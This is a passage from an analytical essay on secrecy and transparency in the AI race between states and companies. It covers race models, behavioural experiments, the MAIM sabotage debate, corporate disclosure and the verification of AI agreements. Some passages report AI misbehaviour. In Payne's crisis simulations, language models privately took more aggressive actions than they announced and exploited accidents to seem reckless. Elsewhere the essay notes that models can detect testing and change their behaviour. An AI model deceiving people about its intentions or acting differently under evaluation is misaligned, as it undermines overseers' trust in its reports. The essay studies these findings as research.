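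If companies are slow to detect whether a rival has stopped, the one that stops first falls behind while the other continues, and it still faces the risk the other is creating. With a long enough delay, each company's best response to a rival that never stops is never to stop either. Both then continue until disaster occurs, although both would have preferred to stop together. Faster detection prevents this but creates a smaller problem, because each company would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. They may therefore go somewhat too far, though by less as detection gets faster.

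The companies must also trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival is a "crazy type" that would never stop. If each company thinks this is likely enough, both race to disaster. If each thinks it is very unlikely, two sensible companies almost always stop. In between, either outcome is possible, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse. A company then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so one that would have stopped unconditionally now waits. Detection has to get much faster before stopping early becomes stable again.

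This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which publicity is dangerous, because the two models concern different facts about a rival. Their teams become reckless when they learn that a rival is close behind, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep going because they cannot tell whether their rival has stopped. A state could in principle prove that it had stopped without showing how much progress it had made, but in practice evidence of one may reveal a good deal about the other.

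### Volunteers in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited volunteers online, matched them in pairs and told them to imagine running competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, which the two split if they tied.

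Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% ceiling therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The rules rewarded players for being slightly more reckless than their opponent. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them played Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 points, even under the 90% ceiling. But if both always played Unsafe under that ceiling, they could expect only about 7 points each.

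The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players were about as likely to choose Unsafe under the 60% ceiling as under the 90% one, and the risk they accepted in a separate test did not predict how they played. The experimenters added the 10% ceiling later.

They then looked for other patterns in 338 participants' choices from the second round onward. The clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last move. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

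The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just played Safe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among those who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds were slightly lower for each step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again with new participants. They also warn that the results do not show that one move caused the next.

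The experiment does not test opacity, because the players could always see each other's previous move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. This is close to the public condition in Armstrong and colleagues' model, except that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a disaster in the model hurts everyone. Players might be more careful if they could ruin their opponent as well, or less careful if much of the harm fell on someone else.

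Experimenters could test opacity with almost the same game by showing both positions to some pairs, hiding them from others, and comparing how often each group played Unsafe. The models predict that seeing the positions would lead players to choose Unsafe less often when they were far apart and more often when they were close. Players in a third group could choose whether to show their positions, which would address the question that the race models leave open.

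The bargaining models need a different test. Volunteers would secretly pay for strength and then bargain over how to divide a prize, and they would have a costly fight if they could not agree. Experimenters could let some pairs see each other's strength to find out whether secrecy causes fights and whether players would pay to keep their strength secret.

### Simulation games

In simulation games, players can decide what to hide. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions, held between September 2020 and July 2024, of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of very advanced AI. Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. The teams can conduct research and take political action openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides the outcomes, often by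 rolling dice.

Players often used secrecy. Most games involved deception, and stealing AI models or research secrets was among the most common actions. Some players signed a treaty limiting AI research but secretly continued the research. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, they often defected.

Secrecy did not reliably protect the leader. In quite a few games, the side in second place learned through spying or published research that its rival was close to developing the most advanced AI, and attacked to stop it. This resembles preventive war, although the players attacked because of what they had learned, not because they were in doubt. The facilitators also noticed that building up military forces could be less destabilizing than building up cyberattack capabilities. They thought this might be because players could see military forces, while teams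 could prepare for cyberattacks in secret.

No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. Many players knew a lot about AI risk and spent much of the game talking about safety, so ignorance is not a good explanation for this.

These sessions are more useful for suggesting what might happen than for estimating how often it would. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups already interested in AI, and nobody risked anything real by cheating. The rules offered secret actions from the start, so players' use of them is not surprising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran no comparison games in which every team could see everything, so the results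 cannot show whether secrecy made the outcomes worse.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can run many more games with language models than with human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the models announced what they intended to do and then privately chose their actions, which could differ from what they had announced.

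The announcements matched the actions about 70% of the time. Claude mostly did what it announced when the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had announced when it took more serious action. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and won none of them. It became much more aggressive in games with a deadline and won 75% of them, partly because opponents had come to expect restraint. Past behavior can therefore be a poor guide to a rival's intentions when circumstances change.

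Payne also included accidents, in which the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model could tell that the move was unintended, and some models tried to benefit by leaving the impression that they were reckless.

Most of the uncertainty in these games was about intentions. The models' reasoning included the relative size of both nuclear arsenals, so there was no doubt that the other side was armed. The results are therefore much more relevant to bluffing about what a state will do than to hiding what it has.

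It is also unclear how much we can learn about people from the games. Payne reports that a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. In Payne's own games, no model made even a small concession, though human leaders sometimes do. Some of the differences between models may be due to chance, since there were only 21 games across seven scenarios. The stories also varied along with the deadlines, which may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

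Payne's method would work well for testing opacity directly, because the same models could replay the same crisis many times with and without information about each other's arsenals. The results would matter most if governments came to rely on language models for advice in a crisis.

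## What governments and companies show and hide about AI

Real governments and companies choose what to reveal about their AI, so what each side knows isn't set in advance as it is in the race models. Their reasons for revealing or hiding information depend a good deal on whether they are ahead or behind.

### Ahead and behind

A government or company that leads in AI has reasons to keep its work secret. A trained model is a set of files, and a rival that copied them would get the model without paying to develop it. Even learning which methods worked would save the rival from trying the ones that didn't. A rival that learned the leader was close to a breakthrough might also sabotage the project, attack it, or put more money into its own.

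The leader may still want people to know it is leading. Allies and customers prefer to depend on whoever has the best technology, and a rival that is far behind might decide that racing is hopeless. But a display of strength discourages only rivals that can accept second place. If a rival expects the winner to dominate it, a clearer lead gives it more reason to act.

A laggard may want investors to think it has nearly caught up and the leader's government to think it is no threat. Export controls complicate this. If a company announces an excellent model trained on few chips, some foreign officials will conclude that the controls have failed and should end, while others will want to tighten them.

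| Position | Reasons to hide | Reasons to show | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead | Theft, sabotage, attack, or a rival's greater effort | Attracting allies and customers; discouraging rivals | Understating its lead |
| Close to its rival | A rival that knows the race is close may take more risks | Winning customers and allies from the other side | Announcing results early |
| Far behind | Weakness puts off investors and invites pressure | A harmless laggard is not worth sabotaging | Exaggerating to investors, understating to the leader |

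A state can satisfy many of these motives at once by showing what its models can do while hiding how it made them and what it will have next. This suggests that states racing in AI would often want rivals to be uncertain about their methods and timing, but less often about whether they have good AI at all.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

One active debate about visibility in an AI race concerns sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. It would use cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centers. Each side would expect this and hold back. The three men called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

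A deterrent threat works only if each side can tell roughly what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable". They most want states to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think the leading projects are easy targets today, because the data centers are too large and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have poor security.

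A leader might prefer protecting its project to influencing what a rival believes about it. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leader succeeded and 30 by attacking, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project. If *q* is the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will succeed, an attack prevents an expected loss of 50*q*, so it is worthwhile when *q* is above 60%. If the leader moves its computers into bunkers and the attack's chance of working falls to 35%, *q* must be above about 86%. If that chance falls below 30%, an attack isn't worthwhile even if the rival is certain the leader will succeed. Hiding the project changes only *q*, and a rival that notices the secrecy may raise its estimate.

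Strong security could make small attacks on the leader in an AI race less likely but large ones more likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could see each other's progress well enough for the threat of sabotage to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he points out that spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is much harder to notice. Washington might order sabotage after seeing China stockpile chips that were actually for a national cloud computing service. It could also miss a new model design that put China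 ahead. Arnold expects a country in China's position to spread false information that understates its progress, because looking weak helps protect it from sabotage. Spying makes matters worse, since an agent who can check on a rival's project can often steal from it too.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the development of such systems, points out a circularity in the proposal. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but they cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that they could detect only with those inspections. Models can also improve considerably after their main training, so a test at that stage may miss what they will later do. Abecassis would set the limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers, which outsiders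 can monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility endangers any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their scheme. That is fair, but it does not explain why the leading state would cooperate, since the state most likely to be sabotaged has the most reason to hide its project. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend ambiguity about exactly which actions would bring retaliation. This creates doubt about intentions, which is compatible with open data centers.

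Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, come closest to describing strategic opacity as an option for the United States. The country could reject mutual vulnerability, promise massive retaliation, protect its data centers, and deliberately make it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced American AI is. They call this risky and do not recommend it, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than sabotage threats without clear limits.

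In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney later estimated a roughly 25% chance that the sabotage dynamic would delay AI by at least six months. That figure is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack effectively enough to cause the delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but the reasoning behind them suggests a motive for secrecy. If Washington expected China to attack and expected to give way, its best course might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

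Delaney also notes that people who favor the sabotage regime should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor AI projects and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Few companies would welcome this advice, because security weak enough to let a foreign government look at a model may also let it copy the model.

Other proposals depend less on what each side can see. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A state can build resilience without knowing anything about its rival's progress.

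*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether uncertainty or speed is the greater danger. Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which nobody knows who has what, and thinks a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. But competitors in a hurry may be the least willing to be transparent. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes competitors neglect safety and security. Karl Mueller's chapter lists both concealing AI facilities and offering transparency among the ways to prevent an attack. A government could hide some facilities and show others, but each one it hides makes the ones it shows less reassuring.

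### The Manhattan trap

Some Americans have called for a government program to build superintelligence before China does, modeled on the wartime Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two assumptions behind this plan are reasons to reject it. The plan assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished.

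According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. In the first, China does not realize what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and the United States would not need to either. In the second, China believes it is likely to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. In the third, the United States deceives China about its progress.

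Some doubt that a state could keep a large AI project secret. It would use a great deal of electricity, buy chips through long supply chains and employ researchers whose movements others could track. Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Strict security would also be expensive and might drive away talented people. Concentrating the work in a few places would make it easier to bomb.

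The American lead disappears if China can steal the research, but China has more reason to attack if it cannot. The United States would therefore have to hide both its research and the fact that it was well ahead. Hiding the lead is harder because so many outsiders would see some sign of it.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a state's estimate of its rival can start a race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. If it could see that China's chance was really 5%, it would do better to wait. In this example, if China is behind and exaggerates its progress, it provokes the American project it fears.

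They conclude that both states would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. That threshold is low because racing alone is worth only slightly more than racing together. If racing alone were worth 8, the threshold would rise to one in three, and a state might well be less confident than that about a rival whose laboratories nobody could see.

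The argument is weaker if superintelligence would not be decisive. James Fearon, another contributor to the Kreps and Brundage volume, thinks countermeasures such as decoys and air-gapped systems would keep a well-prepared nuclear arsenal safe even from very advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another for doing something that seems harmless. It also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Secrecy could matter less than Katzke and Futerman suppose while governments remain skeptical, but it could suddenly matter a great deal once they take superintelligence seriously.

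### Promising not to use it

A country that cannot hide its lead in AI might try to persuade others that it means no harm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Inspecting American models would not be enough to prove this, because it depends on what the United States intends.

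In theories of costly signals, a state shows that it is sincere through actions whose consequences would deter an insincere state. A government could, for example, make public promises that it would be embarrassed to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules that govern its AI models' behavior. Two problems make such signals less convincing than usual. A state that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about consequences that matter to it today, such as a damaged reputation. And a sincere government might lose the next election, or change its mind once domination became possible.

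Patell and Guest argue that it is very hard to reassure an adversary that is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power. It is easier if the adversary doubts that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it aggressively. Suppose an adversary puts the chances of these at 50%, 60% and 80%, and would attack if the combined risk was above 15%. Multiplying the three chances gives a combined risk of 24%. The United States could avoid an attack by convincing the adversary that the chance of aggressive use was below 50%. If it had proved that it was about to gain overwhelming power, it would have to bring that chance below 15%.

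The arithmetic gives a leader with peaceful intentions a reason to be modest about its progress, though the numbers are invented and Patell and Guest do not recommend keeping adversaries in doubt about American capabilities. An aggressive leader would have the same reason for modesty, so adversaries could not take it as a sign of peaceful intentions.

### What companies publish

Private companies build most frontier AI, so most of the secrecy about it comes from them. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and training compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes similar partial disclosure at Google, Meta and Anthropic, and treats it as a commercial asset. Models that anyone can download have trailed closed models by 5 to 12 months on standard tests, so companies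 have a commercial reason to keep their best models closed.

A company may leave a number out of a report to protect a trade secret or to keep information from thieves and attackers, or because its marketing department didn't want to publish a disappointing result. The omission would be strategic opacity only if a government had arranged it to keep foreign rivals in doubt.

The best way to distinguish strategic opacity from trade secrecy is to look at which facts are missing. A company with trade secrets hides its methods but advertises its results. A government that wanted rivals to be unsure what its country's AI could do would also have to stop the advertising, and American companies advertise their results constantly.

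AI companies disclose even models that few people can use. In October 2026 Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, yet the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. In both cases rivals had less access to the technology but could still learn that it existed.

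Anthropic has even published figures on the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want spies to watch. In September 2026 it estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, so this was not an intelligence recursion. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders cannot easily check it. But a government trying to hide how close American companies were to automating AI research would be unlikely to want it published.

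Chinese companies are more open in that the leading ones increasingly release models for anyone to download, according to AI Frontiers. This lets foreign researchers study the models directly. The releases have a commercial purpose, since free models win users for companies that are behind. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are still harder to infiltrate than American ones because they have close ties to a state that faces few limits on domestic surveillance.

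### The price of DeepSeek's models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost far less. Financial markets fell, and according to AI Frontiers, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Many people came to believe that a small company had matched Silicon Valley for under $6 million.

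In its technical report on V3, the model on which it based R1, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments, and did not claim that it included salaries or the cost of buying the chips. It later put the cost of the further training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

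The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. This estimate and DeepSeek's published training cost could both be right, though commentators often presented the first as a refutation of the second. DeepSeek's figure was the rental price of a single successful training run, while the SemiAnalysis figure was the price of the equipment a company needs for the experiments that determine what to run.

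Outsiders can partly check the smaller figure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each active parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The reported chip hours come to roughly 10¹⁰ seconds, and an H800 can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a commonly used precision. The chips could therefore have done at most about 10²⁵ calculations, three times what the training needed. Training runs often use only about a third of their chips' capacity, so the claim is plausible.

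Anyone who downloads V3 can count its parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used or how many earlier attempts it discarded. The calculation also doesn't show how many other chips the company had, which American officials wanted to know. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with American export rules, but the United States stopped its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek had good reason to talk about its H800s and say little about any chips it should not have had. Like any company, it also had reason to emphasize its lowest cost. None of this shows that the Chinese government wanted to mislead the United States about China's AI.

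### Who learned from whom

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

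The two governments disagreed about how to interpret Chinese progress that everyone could see. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, losing access to American models would probably slow Chinese companies down, but it would matter much less if they improved mainly through their own research.

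Each side also has an interest in its version. American officials who favor tighter controls would like the gap to be restorable, while Chinese companies would like credit for their work. The companies know how much they distilled, but outsiders cannot clearly tell from a finished model.

Distillation also gives a leading company a commercial reason to hide more, because every answer it sells can help train a competitor. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. If American companies restrict access further, foreign governments will know less about American models, whether or not Washington intends this.

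### What governments disclose

Government rules on AI disclosure mostly require companies to give information to their own regulators. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), companies had to tell the government about plans to train such models, explain how they would reduce the dangers, and share the results of certain safety tests. They did not have to run any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

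Tran describes a Chinese system in which companies file information about their algorithms with the state and undergo security assessments. The European Union's AI Act has strong disclosure requirements on paper, but Tran thinks its protection of trade secrets could make many of them symbolic. Such rules can help a government learn more about its own companies while revealing little to foreign rivals, which in the race models corresponds to a state learning its own capability without making it public.

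Leaders' public statements are much less reserved. Trump has insisted that the United States is "leading China, and all others" and will continue to do so. China's government has published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China publicly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people, though the Manhattan Project itself was so secret that most of the people who worked on it didn't know its purpose.

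These statements are poor evidence of capability, since politicians would make similar claims with a small lead or none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, despite the American belief that a race is already underway. Washington may be overestimating China's ambition without China trying to deceive it. Much of the American overestimate of Soviet missiles during the missile gap also came from analysts' own assumptions, although Khrushchev's boasts contributed.

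Governments keep AI secret mainly in military work. Patell and Guest mention contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts are public, but much of what the military does with the models is classified. Armed forces routinely classify how they use equipment, even equipment anyone can buy, so this secrecy is weak evidence of a special policy for AI.

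Foreign governments may treat a company's achievements as the state's. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. A company's product launch can therefore change a foreign government's estimate of American strength, even if no American official meant to send a signal.

### What a rival can find out

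Much of what makes AI profitable also makes it hard to keep secret. Companies need customers, who want to know what a model can do, and investors, who want to know what their money is buying. A rival government can pay for access to a released model and test it. Employees change jobs and take what they know with them. Satellites can photograph data centers and their power supplies, so a rival can estimate how much computing capacity a country is adding.

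*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that measurements of AI are often imprecise, and that models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior. Tests of released models also don't reveal how capable a company's unreleased models are. If a rival's best model is six months behind the leader's newest product, and the leader has an internal model that may be up to six months ahead of that product, the real gap is between 6 and 12 months. If AI is speeding up research, those unseen months could contain much more progress than they used to.

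Algorithmic advances are even harder to detect. A data center looks the same from above after its owner discovers a way to train models with half the computation, and much the same whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to do AI research. Wildeford and Delaney think companies might eventually spread training across many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centers produce too much heat for this to be easy. For now, a rival can estimate the other side's computing capacity much better than it can tell how that capacity is used.

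Developers are also uncertain about what their own models can do, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise them. A state may therefore fail to disclose an AI capability because nobody has found it yet, whereas Israel could not have built a bomb without knowing it.

### Is any state copying Israel?

No available evidence shows a state following an Israeli-style policy of opacity for AI. The American and Chinese governments proclaim their ambitions in AI, and companies in both countries publish test results for their models and sell them.

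Some smaller states are deliberately ambiguous about AI. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments and align with different powers on different issues to keep access to both American and Chinese technology. By the definition used here, this is ambiguity about intentions, because it leaves others unsure whose side these states will take, not what AI they possess.

A lack of evidence cannot rule out a secret project. It is stronger evidence against a large project, which would need chips, electricity and well-known researchers, than against a small one built on a model someone else had trained. Better evidence of strategic opacity would be an order forbidding companies to publish test results, or a government's sudden refusal to discuss abilities it used to boast about.

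Both would be easier for a government that had taken control of the leading projects. Hastings-Woodhouse examines such a takeover in the United States without predicting one. A state project would not need to impress customers or investors, and the government could forbid its staff from joining competitors. Rivals would lose much of the information they now get from the market, although they could still see the data centers.

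## What opacity does to the verification of AI agreements

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. Most of that proof would have to come from data centers and laboratories that both countries have reasons to keep private. Arms negotiators have faced the same difficulty for a century and have seldom overcome it.

### Why arms control is rare

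Rival states could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, cannot be the whole reason, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look. They attribute the rarity of such agreements to the transparency-security trade-off: letting a rival look can also make a state easier to attack. The same trade-off made Saddam wary of inspectors.

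In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. A deal has to meet two conditions. The monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state would not gain by it. But the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If the first condition requires more access than the second allows, no deal is possible. In an online appendix, they show that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

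If inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states in this model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make inspections as thorough as necessary. So only the trade-off between transparency and security can prevent agreement in the model.

The great powers limited large warships between the world wars without any inspectors. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on aircraft were harder to verify, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain resisted the inspections that such limits would have required, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The government wanted to hide this weakness from France as well as from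 possible enemies, because it feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that satellites could count. The main exception was the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at almost any missile site, then realized it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

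These cases show that governments worried about what inspectors would see, but they don't show how often that worry decided the outcome. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite espionage as its objection. Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq, but it fits only the later years of Iraq's obstruction.

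### How secrecy can use up the gains from a deal

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states agree on a limit. Compared with keeping the agreement, a state that cheats gains 30 if nobody notices and loses 20 if the other side catches it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 30 − 50*p*, which falls to zero when *p* reaches 0.6.

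The agreement saves each state 10. Let *t* be how open a state is to inspection, from 0 to 1, and suppose the chance of detection equals *t*. A state also loses 15*t* in security by being open, so the agreement is worth having only if *t* is below about 0.67. A deal is possible when *t* is between 0.6 and 0.67.

If each state values its rival's doubt more highly, so that it loses 20*t* from openness, neither will accept a *t* above 0.5. No deal is then possible, even though neither state is more inclined to cheat than before.

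| Version of the example | Openness needed | Most openness a state will accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.60 | 0.67 | Yes, barely |
| Opacity is worth more (openness costs 20*t*) | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| Undetected cheating gains 60 instead of 30 | 0.75 | 0.67 | No |
| Openness costs 20*t*, but spies and satellites alone detect 40% of cheating | 0.33 | 0.50 | Yes |

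In the last row, openness has to reveal only part of what spies and satellites miss. An opaque state therefore makes agreement harder both by demanding more in return for each step of openness and by hindering foreign intelligence, which makes more openness necessary.

The example simplifies by treating the harm from openness as fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm depends on whether the other side would exploit what it learned. The example also ignores Baliga and Sjöström's finding, in their game, that inspections can encourage arming.

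### What each check would reveal

AI looks more like interwar aviation than like battleships, because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for states that want to restrain military competition in such technologies without giving up valuable civilian uses. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or analyze military intelligence. A single data center may also hold a company's models, methods and customer data, so an inspection of one could expose the others.

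*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared work matches its description, and that the state is not doing undeclared large-scale work. The second task requires accounting for all the computing at known data centers and looking for hidden ones.

| Check | What it can establish | What else it may reveal | What it can miss |
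|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing capacity a state has declared | Industrial strength, and chips the state was not supposed to have | Chips outside the count |
| Data center locations and power use | Where the capacity is and how hard it is running | Targets for an attack | What the chips are computing |
| Records of training runs | Whether a declared run stayed under a limit | The size and timing of the next model, and perhaps code and data | Runs elsewhere |
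| Model tests | What a model can do on chosen tasks | How far ahead or behind the state is | Abilities the tests do not bring out, and models nobody submits |
| Algorithms | How efficiently a state uses its chips | The methods themselves | Discoveries that researchers have not yet written down |

Rivals can already estimate much of what is in the first two rows from satellite images and trade data, so a state gives up less by confirming it. The exception is a state that obtained its chips illegally.

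Tests of AI models measure the capabilities that an opaque state wants to hide. In the race models, two states that learn they are close may both take more risks. A test that reports only whether an AI model is above or below an agreed threshold would reveal less than a score, but a leading state might still not want to admit that its model was above the threshold.

Algorithms are the hardest to inspect because an inspector who understands a training method has acquired it, unlike one who examines a missile.

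### Limiting inputs instead of abilities

Many proposals would therefore limit training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on compute in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, as a stand-in. Ideally, governments might require international approval of a case that a system is safe, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify such a requirement.

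If the limit were 10²⁶ calculations, inspectors would only have to learn that each training run stayed below it. One state might have an excellent model and the other a mediocre one, and the inspections wouldn't reveal which state had the better model. A government that wanted to keep its rival unsure about the quality of its models could accept such inspections much more easily than model tests.

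But a limit that reveals little about ability may also do little to restrict it. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis for its highly capable R1, with about a thirtieth of the computing this limit would allow. If better methods doubled the efficiency of training every year, a run at the limit three years from now would achieve what takes eight times as much computing today. Negotiators could lower the limit each year to compensate, but to do this well they would need to know how quickly each side's methods were improving, which is among the facts both sides would most want to hide.

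A limit on pre-training also doesn't cover later training or how a laboratory uses the finished model. A state could comply and still run thousands of copies of a model to do AI research. The safety organization Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most serious risks may arise from such internal use, often long before a release. To detect it, inspectors would have to examine the work itself to tell research apart from ordinary work for customers on the same chips. A limit on inputs was supposed to avoid that kind of inspection.

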